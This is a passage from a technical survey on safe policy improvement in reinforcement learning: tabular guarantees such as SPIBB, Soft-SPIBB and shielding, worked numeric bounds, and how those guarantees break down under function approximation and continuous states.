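# What survives of tabular safety guarantees once function approximation enters

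## What a tabular safety guarantee says and what it assumes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by acting and receiving numerical rewards. Its best-known successes are in games and simulators, where mistakes harm no one. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that in clinical trials, online education or recommendation systems, the patients, students and customers are part of the environment, so an agent's early mistakes affect real people. This is one reason researchers have looked for theorems that bound how bad a newly learned policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) can be.

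Most of these theorems concern the tabular setting, where a problem has few enough states for a computer to keep a separate table entry for each. Larger problems need function approximation, which replaces the table with a formula that has fewer parameters than there are states, such as a linear model or a neural network. The theorems do not automatically hold for these problems. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) describes what can go wrong in policy iteration, a method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. In the tabular setting, each new policy is at least as good as the last, but with function approximation, errors in the evaluation step can corrupt the updates and make the policies oscillate or diverge, even with unlimited data.

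### Policies, values and visits

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) includes experiments on a small MDP, a five-by-five grid in which the agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 on reaching the opposite corner. A move goes in the chosen direction 75% of the time and otherwise slips sideways or backwards. The grid has 25 states and four actions, so a table of 100 entries covers every state-action pair.

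A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward fourteen steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one, and the effective planning horizon, 1/(1−γ), is 20 steps. J(π) is the expected return from the starting state.

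Four more quantities appear in nearly every proof:

- The value V^π(s) is the expected return of policy π from state s onwards.
- The action value Q^π(s,a) is the same thing when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards.
- The advantage A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s) is how much better action a is than the policy's average action in that state.
- The occupancy d^π(s) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s. In symbols, d^π(s) = (1−γ) Σ γ^t Pr(s_t = s), and the shares add up to one.

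### Three promises under one name

Laroche and colleagues call safety in reinforcement learning "an overloaded term", and at least three different promises go by that name.

One promise is that a new policy will be no worse than a baseline, the policy already in use. Since the agent learns from a limited dataset, nobody can promise this with certainty. The usual form is

P( J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

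where π_b is the baseline. The number ζ is the tolerated shortfall, in units of return. The number δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, typically because the data happened to be misleading. With δ = 0.05, the learning procedure may produce a policy that falls short by more than ζ for one dataset in twenty. (Laroche and colleagues use a Bayesian version, in which the probability ranges over the environments that remain plausible given the data.) It is easy to misread δ as the probability of an accident in operation, which it is not. If the baseline crashes the helicopter once a week, a policy that crashes it once a week has kept this promise perfectly.

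Another guarantee is a limit on expected cost. The usual model is the constrained MDP, which goes back to Eitan Altman's 1999 book. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes it as the prevalent formalism of recent years. Each step carries a cost as well as a reward, and the agent maximises return subject to J_C(π) ≤ D, where J_C(π) is the expected discounted cost and D is the limit. The guarantee does not involve a baseline. Because the limit applies to the expected cost, a limit of 25 permits a policy whose cost is 0 in half of its runs and 50 in the other half.

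The remaining guarantee comes from robust MDPs, in which the designer specifies a set of plausible transition models, called the uncertainty set, and judges each policy by its return under the model in the set that is worst for that policy. If the set contains the true environment, the policy's real return cannot be lower than this worst-case return, but it can still be poor. In Laroche and colleagues' grid experiment, a robust planner learned to ignore the goal and stay in the middle of the grid, where the data were densest and the models therefore differed least. Its policies had the best worst-case return available but performed far below the baseline.

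### What the promise costs, and when it is empty

For the baseline promise, Laroche and colleagues work from an earlier theorem by Marek Petrik and colleagues. Take the policy that is optimal in the model estimated from the data. It keeps the promise if every state-action pair occurs in the dataset at least

N = 8 V_max² / (ζ² (1−γ)²) × log( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ )

times, where V_max is the largest possible return and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Putting in the numbers for the grid is instructive. With V_max = 1, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and ζ = 0.1, the formula requires about 8.2 million visits to each of the 100 pairs. The baseline in that grid scores 0.4 and the best policy 0.6, so ζ = 0.1 is hardly a strict tolerance. The term 2^|S| sits inside a logarithm, which makes the requirement grow roughly in proportion to the number of states, for every pair separately.

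With less data, the theorem remains true, but its bound may be vacuous, meaning that it would hold for any policy. The proof measures how far the estimated next-state probabilities can be from the true ones by summing the absolute differences, and this sum cannot exceed 2 for any two probability distributions. In all the experiments of Laroche and colleagues, the largest error term would have been exactly 2, which makes the bound vacuous. The learned policy may still be excellent, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

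Whether a bound is vacuous depends on what it is compared with. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares its accuracy bounds for language models with both random guessing and the model's accuracy before training. Comparing a bound with the alternatives seems right for safety too, since a deployer wants to know whether the bound could change the decision. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes basing the deployment decision on a related quantity, a running upper limit on how far the current policy is from the best one. The policy is deployed when the limit drops below the tolerance, and otherwise more data is collected. For tabular MDPs, this limit can be computed efficiently.

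### The performance difference lemma

Many improvement theorems start from a single identity. It usually carries the names of Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, though *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits Ronald Howard's work of 1960. For any old policy π and new policy π′,

J(π′) − J(π) = E[ A^π(s,a) ] / (1−γ),

where the states s come from the occupancy of the new policy π′ and the actions a from π′ itself.

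The proof takes the discounted sum of the old policy's advantages for the actions an agent takes while following the new policy. Each advantage is the expected value of r + γV^π(s′) − V^π(s), the reward plus the discounted old value of the next state minus the old value of the current one. In the discounted sum, the value of each next state appears with a plus sign at one step and a minus sign at the following step, so all the values cancel except that of the starting state. This leaves the new policy's return minus the old policy's value at the starting state, and the average of this difference is the left-hand side. Dividing by 1−γ converts an average per step into a total.

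Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) observe in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* that, by the lemma, if the new policy's expected advantage is nonnegative in every state, its return cannot be lower than the old policy's, however often it visits each state. In a table with exact values, choosing the action with the highest Q^π in every state always meets this condition, so exact policy iteration never lowers the return.

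When values are estimated, Schulman and colleagues expect that the expected advantage will typically be negative in some states, and the sign of the total then depends on how much weight those states carry. The weights are how often the new policy visits each state, and nobody has run that policy yet. Suppose the new policy gains 1 unit per step in the states where the old policy spends 99% of its time, and loses 20 in a state where the old policy spends the other 1%. Averaged over the old policy's visits, the change looks like a gain of 0.79 per step. If the new policy spends 10% of its time in the bad state, the average is a loss of 1.1.

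Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021) note in *Safe Policy Iteration* that estimating the new occupancy directly is very demanding, because each candidate policy needs its own estimate. The common substitute is to use the old policy's visits and keep the new policy close to the old one. They prove that the two occupancies differ by at most γ/(1−γ) times the average change in the action probabilities. At γ = 0.95 that factor is 19. Moving 5% of the probability from one action to another in every state is a change of 0.1, so the bound allows the occupancies to differ by 1.9 out of a possible 2. Real shifts are often much smaller, but one cannot assume this when proving a guarantee.

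Swapping the two policies in the lemma does not help much. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* gives a version that uses the states the old policy visits, but its formula contains the new policy's action values, which are just as unknown. The difficulty also extends to the other two guarantees. With costs in place of rewards, the same identity gives the change in expected cost. In worst-case planning, the relevant visits are those of the new policy in the model that is worst for that policy, as *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) sets out, so they depend on both the policy and the model.

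Kakade and Langford also bound the loss from acting greedily on inaccurate values. If the largest error in any state is ε, the value of the new policy can fall by as much as 2γε/(1−γ). At γ = 0.95 this is 38ε, so an error in a single state of 3% of the range of possible values is enough to make the bound vacuous.

### The Bellman update, with and without a table

The values themselves usually come from repeated Bellman updates. To evaluate a policy, the program replaces its estimate for each state by the expected reward plus γ times the estimate for the next state:

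new V(s) = E[ r + γV(s′) ].

In a table, this update converges from any starting point. If the largest error in the table is 10, the update averages over next-state estimates that are each off by at most 10, then multiplies the result by 0.95, so no entry is off by more than 9.5 afterwards. After 45 rounds, the largest error is at most a tenth of its original size. An update with this property is called a contraction in the maximum norm. Most tabular proofs rely on this property, which requires every entry to be free to take its updated value.

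Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, constructed a two-state example of what happens when the table's entries cannot be set independently. The process always moves from the state "start" to the state "end" and stays there. There are no decisions or rewards, so both true values are 0. The program estimates both values with one parameter w, giving start the value w and end the value 2w. Setting w = 0 represents the true values exactly.

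Both states lead to end, whose current estimate is 2w, so the Bellman update gives both of them the target 2γw. The program cannot represent two equal values other than zero. It therefore picks the new parameter w′ that fits best by least squares, with equal weight on the two states, which means minimising

(w′ − 2γw)² + (2w′ − 2γw)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 10w′ = 12γw, or w′ = (6γ/5)w. The multiplier exceeds 1 when γ is above 5/6. At γ = 0.95 it is 1.14, so the estimate grows by 14% with each update, although the true value is zero. Starting from 1, w reaches about 700 after fifty updates.

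The growth comes from the least-squares fit, as one round worked by hand shows. With w = 1, the estimates are 1 and 2. The Bellman update changes them to 1.9 and 1.9, which reduces the largest error, as it would in a table. The least-squares fit then changes them to 1.14 and 2.28, which makes the largest error higher than it was at the start. This happens even though the data and the optimisation are sound and the right answer can be represented.

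The equal weighting matters, however. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning*, showed that linear approximation converges when training uses states as often as the system visits them. At γ = 0.95, a process that begins in start spends 5% of its discounted time there. With weights of 5% and 95%, the multiplier in the example drops to 0.96 and the estimate shrinks toward zero, as it should. The multiplier exceeds 1 once start has more than about 18% of the weight. An agent that learns from data someone else collected has no control over these weights.

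### Realizability, completeness and coverage

Realizability is the assumption that the function class, meaning all the functions the parameters can express, contains the true value function. The example satisfies this assumption at w = 0. Completeness is the assumption that applying the Bellman update to any function in the class gives a function in the class. The example violates completeness because the update turns (w, 2w) into (2γw, 2γw).

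Completeness is an awkward assumption because a richer class can violate it more than a poorer one, as Jiang and Xie emphasise. In the two-state example, a class that contains only the zero function is complete, because the update of zero is zero. Expanding the class to include every value of w makes it incomplete, but letting the two estimates vary independently, as in a table, makes it complete again. An engineer whose network fails the condition therefore cannot count on a larger network to fix the problem.

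Coverage is how well the data represent the states and actions that a policy would visit. A common measure is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of the policy's occupancy of a pair to that pair's share of the data. Jiang and Xie derive a bound on the error in a policy's estimated return that grows with the square root of this ratio. The ratio is infinite if the policy would visit a pair that the data never contain.

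*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that in large state spaces, realizability and good coverage together are not enough for any algorithm working from a reasonable amount of fixed data, even when the function class contains the value function of every policy. A table satisfies realizability and completeness because it can hold any function. With or without a table, coverage has to come from the data, which is why the tabular theorems include visit counts.

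### The assumptions at stake

The guarantees in the following cases rest on different combinations of five assumptions. The first is that the set of states is finite. This is formally true of Tetris, but the game as Tsitsiklis and Van Roy describe it, with 200 squares and seven kinds of piece, has some 10^61 possible configurations. It is not true of a robot arm, whose positions form a continuum. The second is that the data contain enough visits to each state-action pair, which is unrealistic when most states never occur twice. The third is that the occupancy of the new policy is known, or is close enough to that of the old one. The fourth is that the values are accurate in every state, whereas training a network usually reduces an average error over the states in the data. The fifth is that the worst case can be computed. This can be difficult even in a table: Petrik and colleagues proved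 that finding the policy with the best worst-case improvement over a baseline is NP-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm exists for it unless P = NP.

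## Improving on a baseline policy by counting visits

A hospital or company often has a policy in use and a record of its results, but cannot freely try alternatives. How far it can trust a change to the policy depends on how often the record shows the new action taken in the same state. In a finite table, these occurrences can be counted, and the best-known guarantees for improving on a baseline policy rely on the counts.

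### From visit counts to a set of models

Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, estimate each transition probability by the share of recorded visits to a state-action pair that led to a given next state. They then form an uncertainty set around the estimate. It contains every model whose next-state probabilities for each pair differ from the estimated ones by at most e(s,a), adding up the absolute differences, where

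e(s,a) = √[ (2 / N(s,a)) × log( |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) ]

and N(s,a) is the number of visits to the pair. With probability at least 1 − δ, this set contains the true environment.

The term 2^|S| appears because the summed difference between two distributions is twice the largest error in the probability of any group of next states. There are 2^|S| possible groups, and the proof has to rule out a large error in every one. In the five-by-five grid of Laroche and colleagues, with δ = 0.05, a state-action pair needs 13 visits before e(s,a) drops below 2, the largest possible difference between two distributions. After 1,000 visits, e(s,a) is about 0.22.

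Petrik and colleagues look for the policy with the largest guaranteed gain over the baseline, the one that maximises the smallest value of J(π) − J(π_b) over all models in the set. Both returns in each difference come from the same model, unlike in a more common test, which accepts a new policy only if its worst-case return exceeds the baseline's best-case return. Suppose both policies end up in a poorly understood state worth either +10 or −10, and the new policy earns 1 more on the way there. The common test compares −9 with +10 and rejects the new policy, even though it is better by 1 whichever model is true.

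The best policy under this criterion may have to randomise. Suppose there are two plausible models. One action beats the baseline by 1 in the first model and ties with it in the second, and another action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees a gain, but choosing between them by a coin toss guarantees an expected gain of 0.5.

Even computing the guaranteed gain of one given policy is NP-hard. In ordinary worst-case planning, a program can look for the worst next-state probabilities separately for each state-action pair. Here the same probabilities also affect the baseline, so a choice that hurts the new policy may hurt the baseline just as much. The problem becomes tractable if the baseline's transitions are known exactly, and Petrik and colleagues propose an approximate algorithm that assumes they are. Laroche and colleagues object that when the baseline takes every action with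 some probability, this amounts to assuming the whole estimated model is correct.

The simplest alternative is to make that assumption openly and compute the best policy for the estimated model. Petrik and colleagues prove that its return falls short of the true optimum by at most

2γR_max / (1−γ)² × (the largest e(s,a) over all pairs),

where R_max is the largest reward. A single rarely tried pair therefore determines the bound for the entire problem, even if no sensible policy would go near it. This is where the requirement of millions of visits to every pair comes from. In practice, according to Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, the smallest count in a dataset is almost always zero, even on very small tasks.

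### Copying the baseline where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues' answer is an algorithm called SPIBB, short for safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping. Its starting point is the percentile criterion, which Delage and Mannor proposed in 2010: find the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy the baseline promise with probability at least 1 − δ. SPIBB gives up on finding the best such policy and settles for one that it can compute quickly. It works as follows:

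1. Count the visits to each state-action pair, and mark a pair as rare if its count is below a threshold, N∧.
2. In each state, give every rare action exactly the probability it has under the baseline.
3. Give all the remaining probability to whichever of the well-sampled actions has the highest estimated value.
4. Recompute the values of the resulting policy in the estimated model, and repeat from step 3 until the policy stops changing.

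Laroche and colleagues illustrate step 3 with a state that has four actions. The last column shows a relaxed variant, which may lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it.

| Action | Estimated value | Data | Baseline | SPIBB | Relaxed variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | rare | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | well sampled | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | well sampled | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
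| 4 | 4 | rare | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 looks best, but its estimate is based on too little data, so the action's probability stays at 0.2. Action 3 gets the full 0.7 that the baseline split between actions 2 and 3.

The safety proof treats the copied behaviour as part of the environment. Whenever the agent takes a rare action, it does so exactly as often as the baseline did during data collection. The only real choices left are among well-sampled actions, and for those the error bound holds with N∧ in place of the smallest count in the dataset. The proof applies this bound once to the new policy and once to the baseline, which is itself one of the policies SPIBB may choose. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy then falls short of the baseline by at most

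ζ = (4V_max / (1−γ)) × √[ (2/N∧) × log( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) ] − G,

where G is the gain that the estimated model predicts. If G is larger than the first term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees an actual improvement.

The important change from the earlier theorem is that the user can choose N∧ freely, whereas the smallest count is fixed by the data. If the user sets N∧ higher than every count in the dataset, SPIBB returns the baseline unchanged, which is safe. The theorem does not cover the relaxed variant, because reducing a rare action's probability also relies on an estimate from little data.

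Both versions did well in experiments. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for the grid and measured the 1%-CVaR, the mean performance over the worst 1% of runs. Planning on the estimated model improved on the baseline on average but fairly often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even from large datasets. The baseline takes some actions so seldom that a state-action pair may occur only once or twice, and a lucky outcome then looks like a reliable shortcut. SPIBB does not use such sparse evidence, and its worst runs stayed at or above the baseline, with slight exceptions for low thresholds on the smallest datasets. On random 50-state problems with a nearly optimal baseline, Laroche and colleagues judged only the SPIBB algorithms safe among those they compared. With a poor baseline, however, planning on the estimated model did better both on average and in the worst case,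 because almost any change was an improvement.

### How many visits the theorem needs

To choose N∧ before seeing any results, a user can set the predicted gain G to zero and solve the formula for ζ:

N∧ = 32 V_max² × log( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) / ( ζ² (1−γ)² ).

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, tried this on Wet Chicken, a standard test problem. A boat on a river of five by five squares earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall, and returns to the start if it falls. There are 25 states and five actions, and V_max is about 20 once the returns are centred on zero. They chose γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and ζ = 8. The tolerance ζ is generous, because their baseline scores 29.5 and the guarantee therefore allows a score of 21.5, while a policy that picks actions at random scores 20.7.

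With these numbers the logarithm is 25.85 and the other factors multiply to 80,000, so N∧ is about 2.07 million visits per pair. Scholl and colleagues report 1,832,114, which is what the formula gives for δ = 0.95, so they seem to have swapped the probabilities of failure and success. The error hardly affects their conclusion. Even in this small problem, visiting all 125 pairs 2.07 million times would take at least 258 million steps. They excluded SPIBB from their test of the safety bounds because with any reasonable dataset it would just return the baseline.

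The experiments use much smaller thresholds. Laroche and colleagues mostly report results for N∧ between 5 and 20, and Scholl and colleagues used 7 for Wet Chicken when they tuned for performance. Putting N∧ = 7 into the theorem gives a first term of about 4,350, on a task whose returns lie between 0 and 80. For the grid, N∧ = 20 gives about 128, although the largest possible return is 1. No predicted gain can offset errors this large, so the theorem does not explain the good experimental results.

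Part of the gap comes from the proof. Laroche and colleagues suspect that the first term of ζ could be half as large, which would cut the required visits to a quarter, though they have not proved it. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, went after the term 2^|S| instead. They replace an action with many possible next states by a chain of yes-or-no steps: did it lead to the first state; if not, did it lead to the second; and so on. Each step has only two outcomes, so 2^|S| becomes 2². The chain adds auxiliary states, at most |S|²|A| states in total, but this number appears only inside the logarithm:

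N∧ = 32 V_max² × log( 8 |S|² |A|² / δ ) / ( ζ² (1−γ)² ).

The required number of visits per pair now grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The chain exists only in the proof, so the algorithm is unchanged. For Wet Chicken, the new formula gives about 1.18 million visits per pair. A second version replaces the general error bound with one tailored to two outcomes, which lowers this to about 870,000.

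The saving grows with the size of the problem. For 100 states and four actions, with V_max = 1, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the original formula requires about 100 million visits per pair, and the two new ones require about 21 million and 16 million. Wienhöft and colleagues call even these numbers infeasible in practice, so in their experiments they started from a small hand-picked N∧, computed the corresponding ζ, and used the new formulas to find a smaller threshold with the same ζ. On the grid, the second version began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data as ordinary SPIBB. This is a useful gain in efficiency, but the shared ζ is again too large to guarantee anything.

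### Counting when no state repeats

In a continuous state space, such as the position and velocity of a vehicle, the method fails in two ways. Almost no state occurs twice, so nearly every count is 0 or 1, every pair is rare, and SPIBB copies the baseline everywhere. Also, |S| is infinite, so ζ is infinite for any threshold.

Tetris, which is finite but has 10^61 configurations, shows that the two problems are separate. The logarithm in the original formula is about 7 × 10^60 for Tetris, while in Wienhöft and colleagues' formula it is only about 290, some twenty times its value for Wet Chicken. But their formula still requires millions of visits to a state-action pair before the policy may change there, and a game of Tetris almost never returns to the same configuration.

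The usual substitute is a pseudo-count, a number that stands in for the visit count and also gives credit for similar states. Researchers first developed pseudo-counts for exploration, where the agent seeks out whatever it has seldom seen. Laroche and colleagues use a simple one based on distance:

Ñ(s,a) = Σ max( 0, 1 − d(s, s_i) ),

where the sum runs over all recorded states s_i in which the agent took action a, and d is the ordinary straight-line distance. Three recorded states at distances 0.2, 0.5 and 1.3 contribute 0.8, 0.5 and 0, for a pseudo-count of 1.3.

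A pseudo-count of 10 can therefore mean ten visits to the same state or a hundred visits to states at distance 0.9. The error bound behind SPIBB applies only to the first case, because it assumes repeated draws from one next-state distribution. Nearby states have different distributions, and how much they differ depends on the environment. Near the edge of a cliff, for example, a small change in position can matter a great deal. The pseudo-count also depends on the units, since measuring position in centimetres instead of metres would make every other state look far away.

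Such errors do less harm in exploration. If a pseudo-count is too high there, the agent misses something worth trying, whereas in SPIBB it lets the policy choose an untested action. Simão and colleagues concluded that the exploration methods were not robust enough for this purpose, and named the lack of a good uncertainty estimate as the main limitation of the SPIBB family.

SPIBB-DQN combines the pseudo-count with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes a state and outputs an estimated value for each action. For each recorded step with reward r and next state s′, training moves the network's estimate towards the target

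y = r + γ [ Σ π_b(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′) + p × max Q(s′,a′) ].

The sum covers the rare actions in s′, the maximum covers the well-sampled ones, and p is the total probability the baseline gives to the well-sampled ones. If no action is rare, the formula is the ordinary DQN target. The advantage is that the program needs no explicit transition model.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, in finite MDPs, these targets have exactly one consistent solution, which equals the values SPIBB would compute from the estimated model. The proof relies on the Bellman update being a contraction and on averaging the targets separately for each pair, so the theorem only relates two tabular computations. Fitting a neural network to the targets can undo the contraction, as in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example. SPIBB-DQN therefore has no theorem about its values or its safety.

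They tested it on a simulated helicopter that starts in one corner of a region with a random velocity. Nine actions set the thrust along two axes, and noise disturbs both position and velocity. An episode ends when the helicopter flies too fast, which gives a reward of −1, or when it leaves the region, which gives a reward that depends on where it exits. The baseline was a partly random DQN whose training they had stopped early. They ran 300 trials for a range of thresholds, on datasets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 transitions.

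Ordinary DQN (N∧ = 0) did clearly worse than the baseline on average, and the mean of its worst 10% of runs was as low as the task allows. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline on average from N∧ = 1 upwards, but its worst 10% of runs beat the baseline only when N∧ was at least 8. This is good evidence that copying the baseline still helps when the counts are only approximate. It is weaker evidence about rare failures than the grid experiment, because the worst 10% of 300 runs is at most 30 runs, while the worst 1% of 100,000 is 1,000. The task also has only a few state dimensions, and Laroche and colleagues chose it because straight-line distance makes sense there.

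### When nobody has written the baseline down

SPIBB has to know the baseline's probabilities in order to copy them. A hospital's records show what doctors did but not how likely they were to do something else. Simão and colleagues therefore estimate the baseline from the data, by taking the share of visits to each state in which each action occurred. They prove that this adds an extra term to the tolerated shortfall,

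(2R_max / (1−γ)) × √[ ( 3 |S| |A| + 4 log(1/δ′) ) / 2n ],

where n is the number of trajectories, meaning complete recorded runs, and the chance of failure rises from δ to δ + 2δ′. One step of the proof relies on an informal argument that the dependence between the estimated baseline and the data can only reduce the error.

This proof, too, is for finite MDPs, and the extra term is large. In the paper's random problems with 50 states and four actions, the largest dataset had 2,000 trajectories. With that dataset and δ′ = 0.05, the term is about 15.6, although no return exceeds 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 49 million trajectories. Raising N∧ does not help, because the term measures uncertainty about the baseline. Longer trajectories do not help either, because the states within a trajectory depend on each other.

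The estimator is not defined for the continuous helicopter task, so Simão and colleagues used two kinds of imitation instead, a neural network that predicts the recorded actions and a ratio of pseudo-counts. They trained each algorithm on 1,000 datasets of each size. The table shows how often the resulting policy scored above the true baseline's average.

| Policy that SPIBB copies | 3,000 transitions | 10,000 transitions |
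|---|---|---|
| True baseline | 92.8% | 99.2% |
| Neural-network imitation | 58.2% | 97.3% |
| Pseudo-count imitation | 51.4% | 93.0% |
| None (Double DQN, a standard deep method) | 0.1% | 7.6% |

With 10,000 transitions, having to estimate the baseline reduces performance only a little. With 3,000, SPIBB beats the baseline only slightly more often than not, because it mostly copies an estimated baseline that is worse than the original. The estimated baselines average 1.47 and 1.22, compared with 2.27 for the original. Soft-SPIBB, a variant that limits each change according to its uncertainty, does better, with success rates of 76% and 79% on the smaller datasets.

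### Deferring to the current policy

*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that does not need to know the baseline policy because it can hand control back to it. The algorithm recommends an action in a state only if the data contain that action there at least N∧ times and its average recorded return is at least as high as the state's average. If no action meets both conditions, the algorithm outputs "defer", and the doctor or existing controller decides as before.

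For finite states, the shortfall is at most

(V_max / (1−γ)) × √[ (1/N∧) × log( C / δ ) ],

where C is the number of pairs with at least N∧ visits. The number of states has disappeared from the formula. SPIBB has to estimate a probability for every possible next state, whereas this method estimates one number per pair, the average return when the baseline takes over afterwards. The performance difference lemma then turns a bound on each advantage into a bound on the total return. For Wet Chicken, with returns between 0 and 80 and all 125 pairs above the threshold, N∧ comes to about 313,000. This is well below the other methods but still far from practical, particularly because the proof counts only one visit per trajectory.

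Sharma and colleagues also have a theorem for continuous states, which SPIBB-DQN lacks. The theorem replaces visits to a state with recorded visits to states within a radius r, and C with the number of balls of that radius needed to cover the well-sampled region. It assumes that the true action values differ by at most ε_r within each ball, and adds 3ε_r to the shortfall to account for this variation. This addition looks too small, because the errors affect the advantage, which the performance difference lemma divides by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.95, the term should be twenty times larger. The data alone cannot confirm any particular ε_r. The continuous version also plans only one step ahead, picking the best action assuming that the baseline makes all later decisions.

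The algorithm was trained on 500 recorded stays of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, with 16 combinations of fluid and drug doses as actions. With N∧ = 50, it deferred to the doctors more than 95% of the time. It was the only method compared whose estimated value exceeded that of the doctors' own decisions, although the estimate comes from past records, not from treating patients. A doctor could review each of the few changes it recommended, which is a practical form of safety that the theorem does not cover.

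All these methods assume that the baseline is acceptable. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a shield that removes dangerous actions before SPIBB chooses among the rest. The user specifies which states are unsafe and which are targets. The program uses the visit counts to compute an interval for each transition probability, then uses the intervals to compute the worst-case probability that an action leads to an unsafe state before a target. The shield blocks the action if this probability reaches a limit θ.

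The proof again assumes a finite state space, and that the user knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. With that knowledge, the shield needs less data than the improvement theorem. In a random problem with 50 states, four actions and four possible next states for each state-action pair, about 500 visits to a pair narrow its intervals to within 0.1 of the estimate.

The limit θ applies to each decision separately and assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. For example, a state might have a safe exit and an action that stays put but carries a 1% risk of disaster each time. Under a limit of 20%, the shield permits staying no matter how often the agent has already stayed. Over a hundred repetitions, the chance of disaster reaches 63%. Galesloot and colleagues say they ignore past risk to keep the computation manageable.

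The shield also changes the baseline used in SPIBB's improvement guarantee. It first removes the blocked actions from the original baseline and spreads their probability evenly over the permitted ones. If this lowers the return, the final policy can satisfy the guarantee and still be worse than the policy in use.

In the experiments, shielding mostly helped, especially with small datasets. The largest test was a maze with two moving ghosts and about 118,000 states, where the worst 1% of shielded runs scored higher than the average unshielded run. With that many states and the threshold used there, N∧ = 3, the first term of SPIBB's original ζ is nearly 19,000 times the largest possible return. Even with Wienhöft and colleagues' formula, it is about 360 times the largest possible return.

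## The Soft-SPIBB safety proof and its refutation

SPIBB's threshold is a sharp cut-off: a single visit can decide whether an action must keep its old probability or may lose all of it. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the cut-off with a budget. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, may change the policy at any state-action pair, provided that in every state

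Σ_a e(s,a) × |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε.

Here e(s,a) is the error bound on the estimated transition probabilities, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N(s,a), and ε is the budget.

Suppose for simplicity that e(s,a) is 1/√N(s,a). An action with 100 visits has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one with 4 visits has 0.5. Moving a share m of the probability from the first to the second changes both probabilities by m, which uses 0.1m + 0.5m = 0.6m of the budget. A budget of 0.12 therefore allows a shift of 20 percentage points. Between two actions with 100 visits each, the same budget allows a shift of 60 points.

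One version of the algorithm uses linear programming to find the best change within the budget. A faster, approximate version moves probability from the action with the lowest estimated value to the action with the largest gain per unit of uncertainty, until it has used up the budget. On random 50-state problems with a nearly optimal baseline, the approximate version did better than SPIBB on average and in the worst 1% of runs. The paper's abstract calls the method "provably-safe".

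### The assumption behind the proof

The proof has to bound the error in the estimated value of each state-action pair. Part of this error comes from the pair's own transition probabilities and is proportional to e(s,a). The rest is γ times the expected error at the next pair, which in turn includes the error at the pair after that. To add up this chain, Nadjahi and colleagues assume that there is a constant κ, smaller than 1/γ, such that for every pair

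E[ e(s′,a′) ] ≤ κ × e(s,a),

where the next state s′ comes from the true environment and the next action a′ from the baseline. In words, the expected uncertainty one step ahead is at most κ times the present uncertainty. The discounted total is then at most

e(s,a) × (1 + γκ + (γκ)² + …) = e(s,a) / (1 − γκ),

which is finite only if γκ is below 1. The budget ε covers the difference between the baseline's next action and the new policy's.

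In a task that never ends, κ must be at least 1, because the state-action pair with the most visits can only lead to pairs with as many visits or fewer. With γ = 0.95, the assumption restricts κ to values between 1 and 1.053.

Even where the assumption holds, the theorem gives a weak bound. It takes the gain that the estimated model predicts and subtracts two error terms, one of which is

(1+γ) / ( (1−γ)² (1−κγ) ) × ε V_max.

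With γ = 0.95 and κ = 1, the term comes to 15,600 ε V_max. Nadjahi and colleagues used ε = 2 on their random problems, so the term is more than 31,000 times V_max.

### The counterexample

*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) showed that the assumption fails in a problem small enough to check by hand. A start state has a single action, which leads to one of n end states with equal probability. Suppose n = 2 and the data contain 100 visits to the start state and 50 to each end state. The uncertainty is proportional to 1/√100 at the start and 1/√50 at the next step, so it grows by a factor of 1.41. With γ = 0.95, the assumption requires this factor to be less than 1.053.

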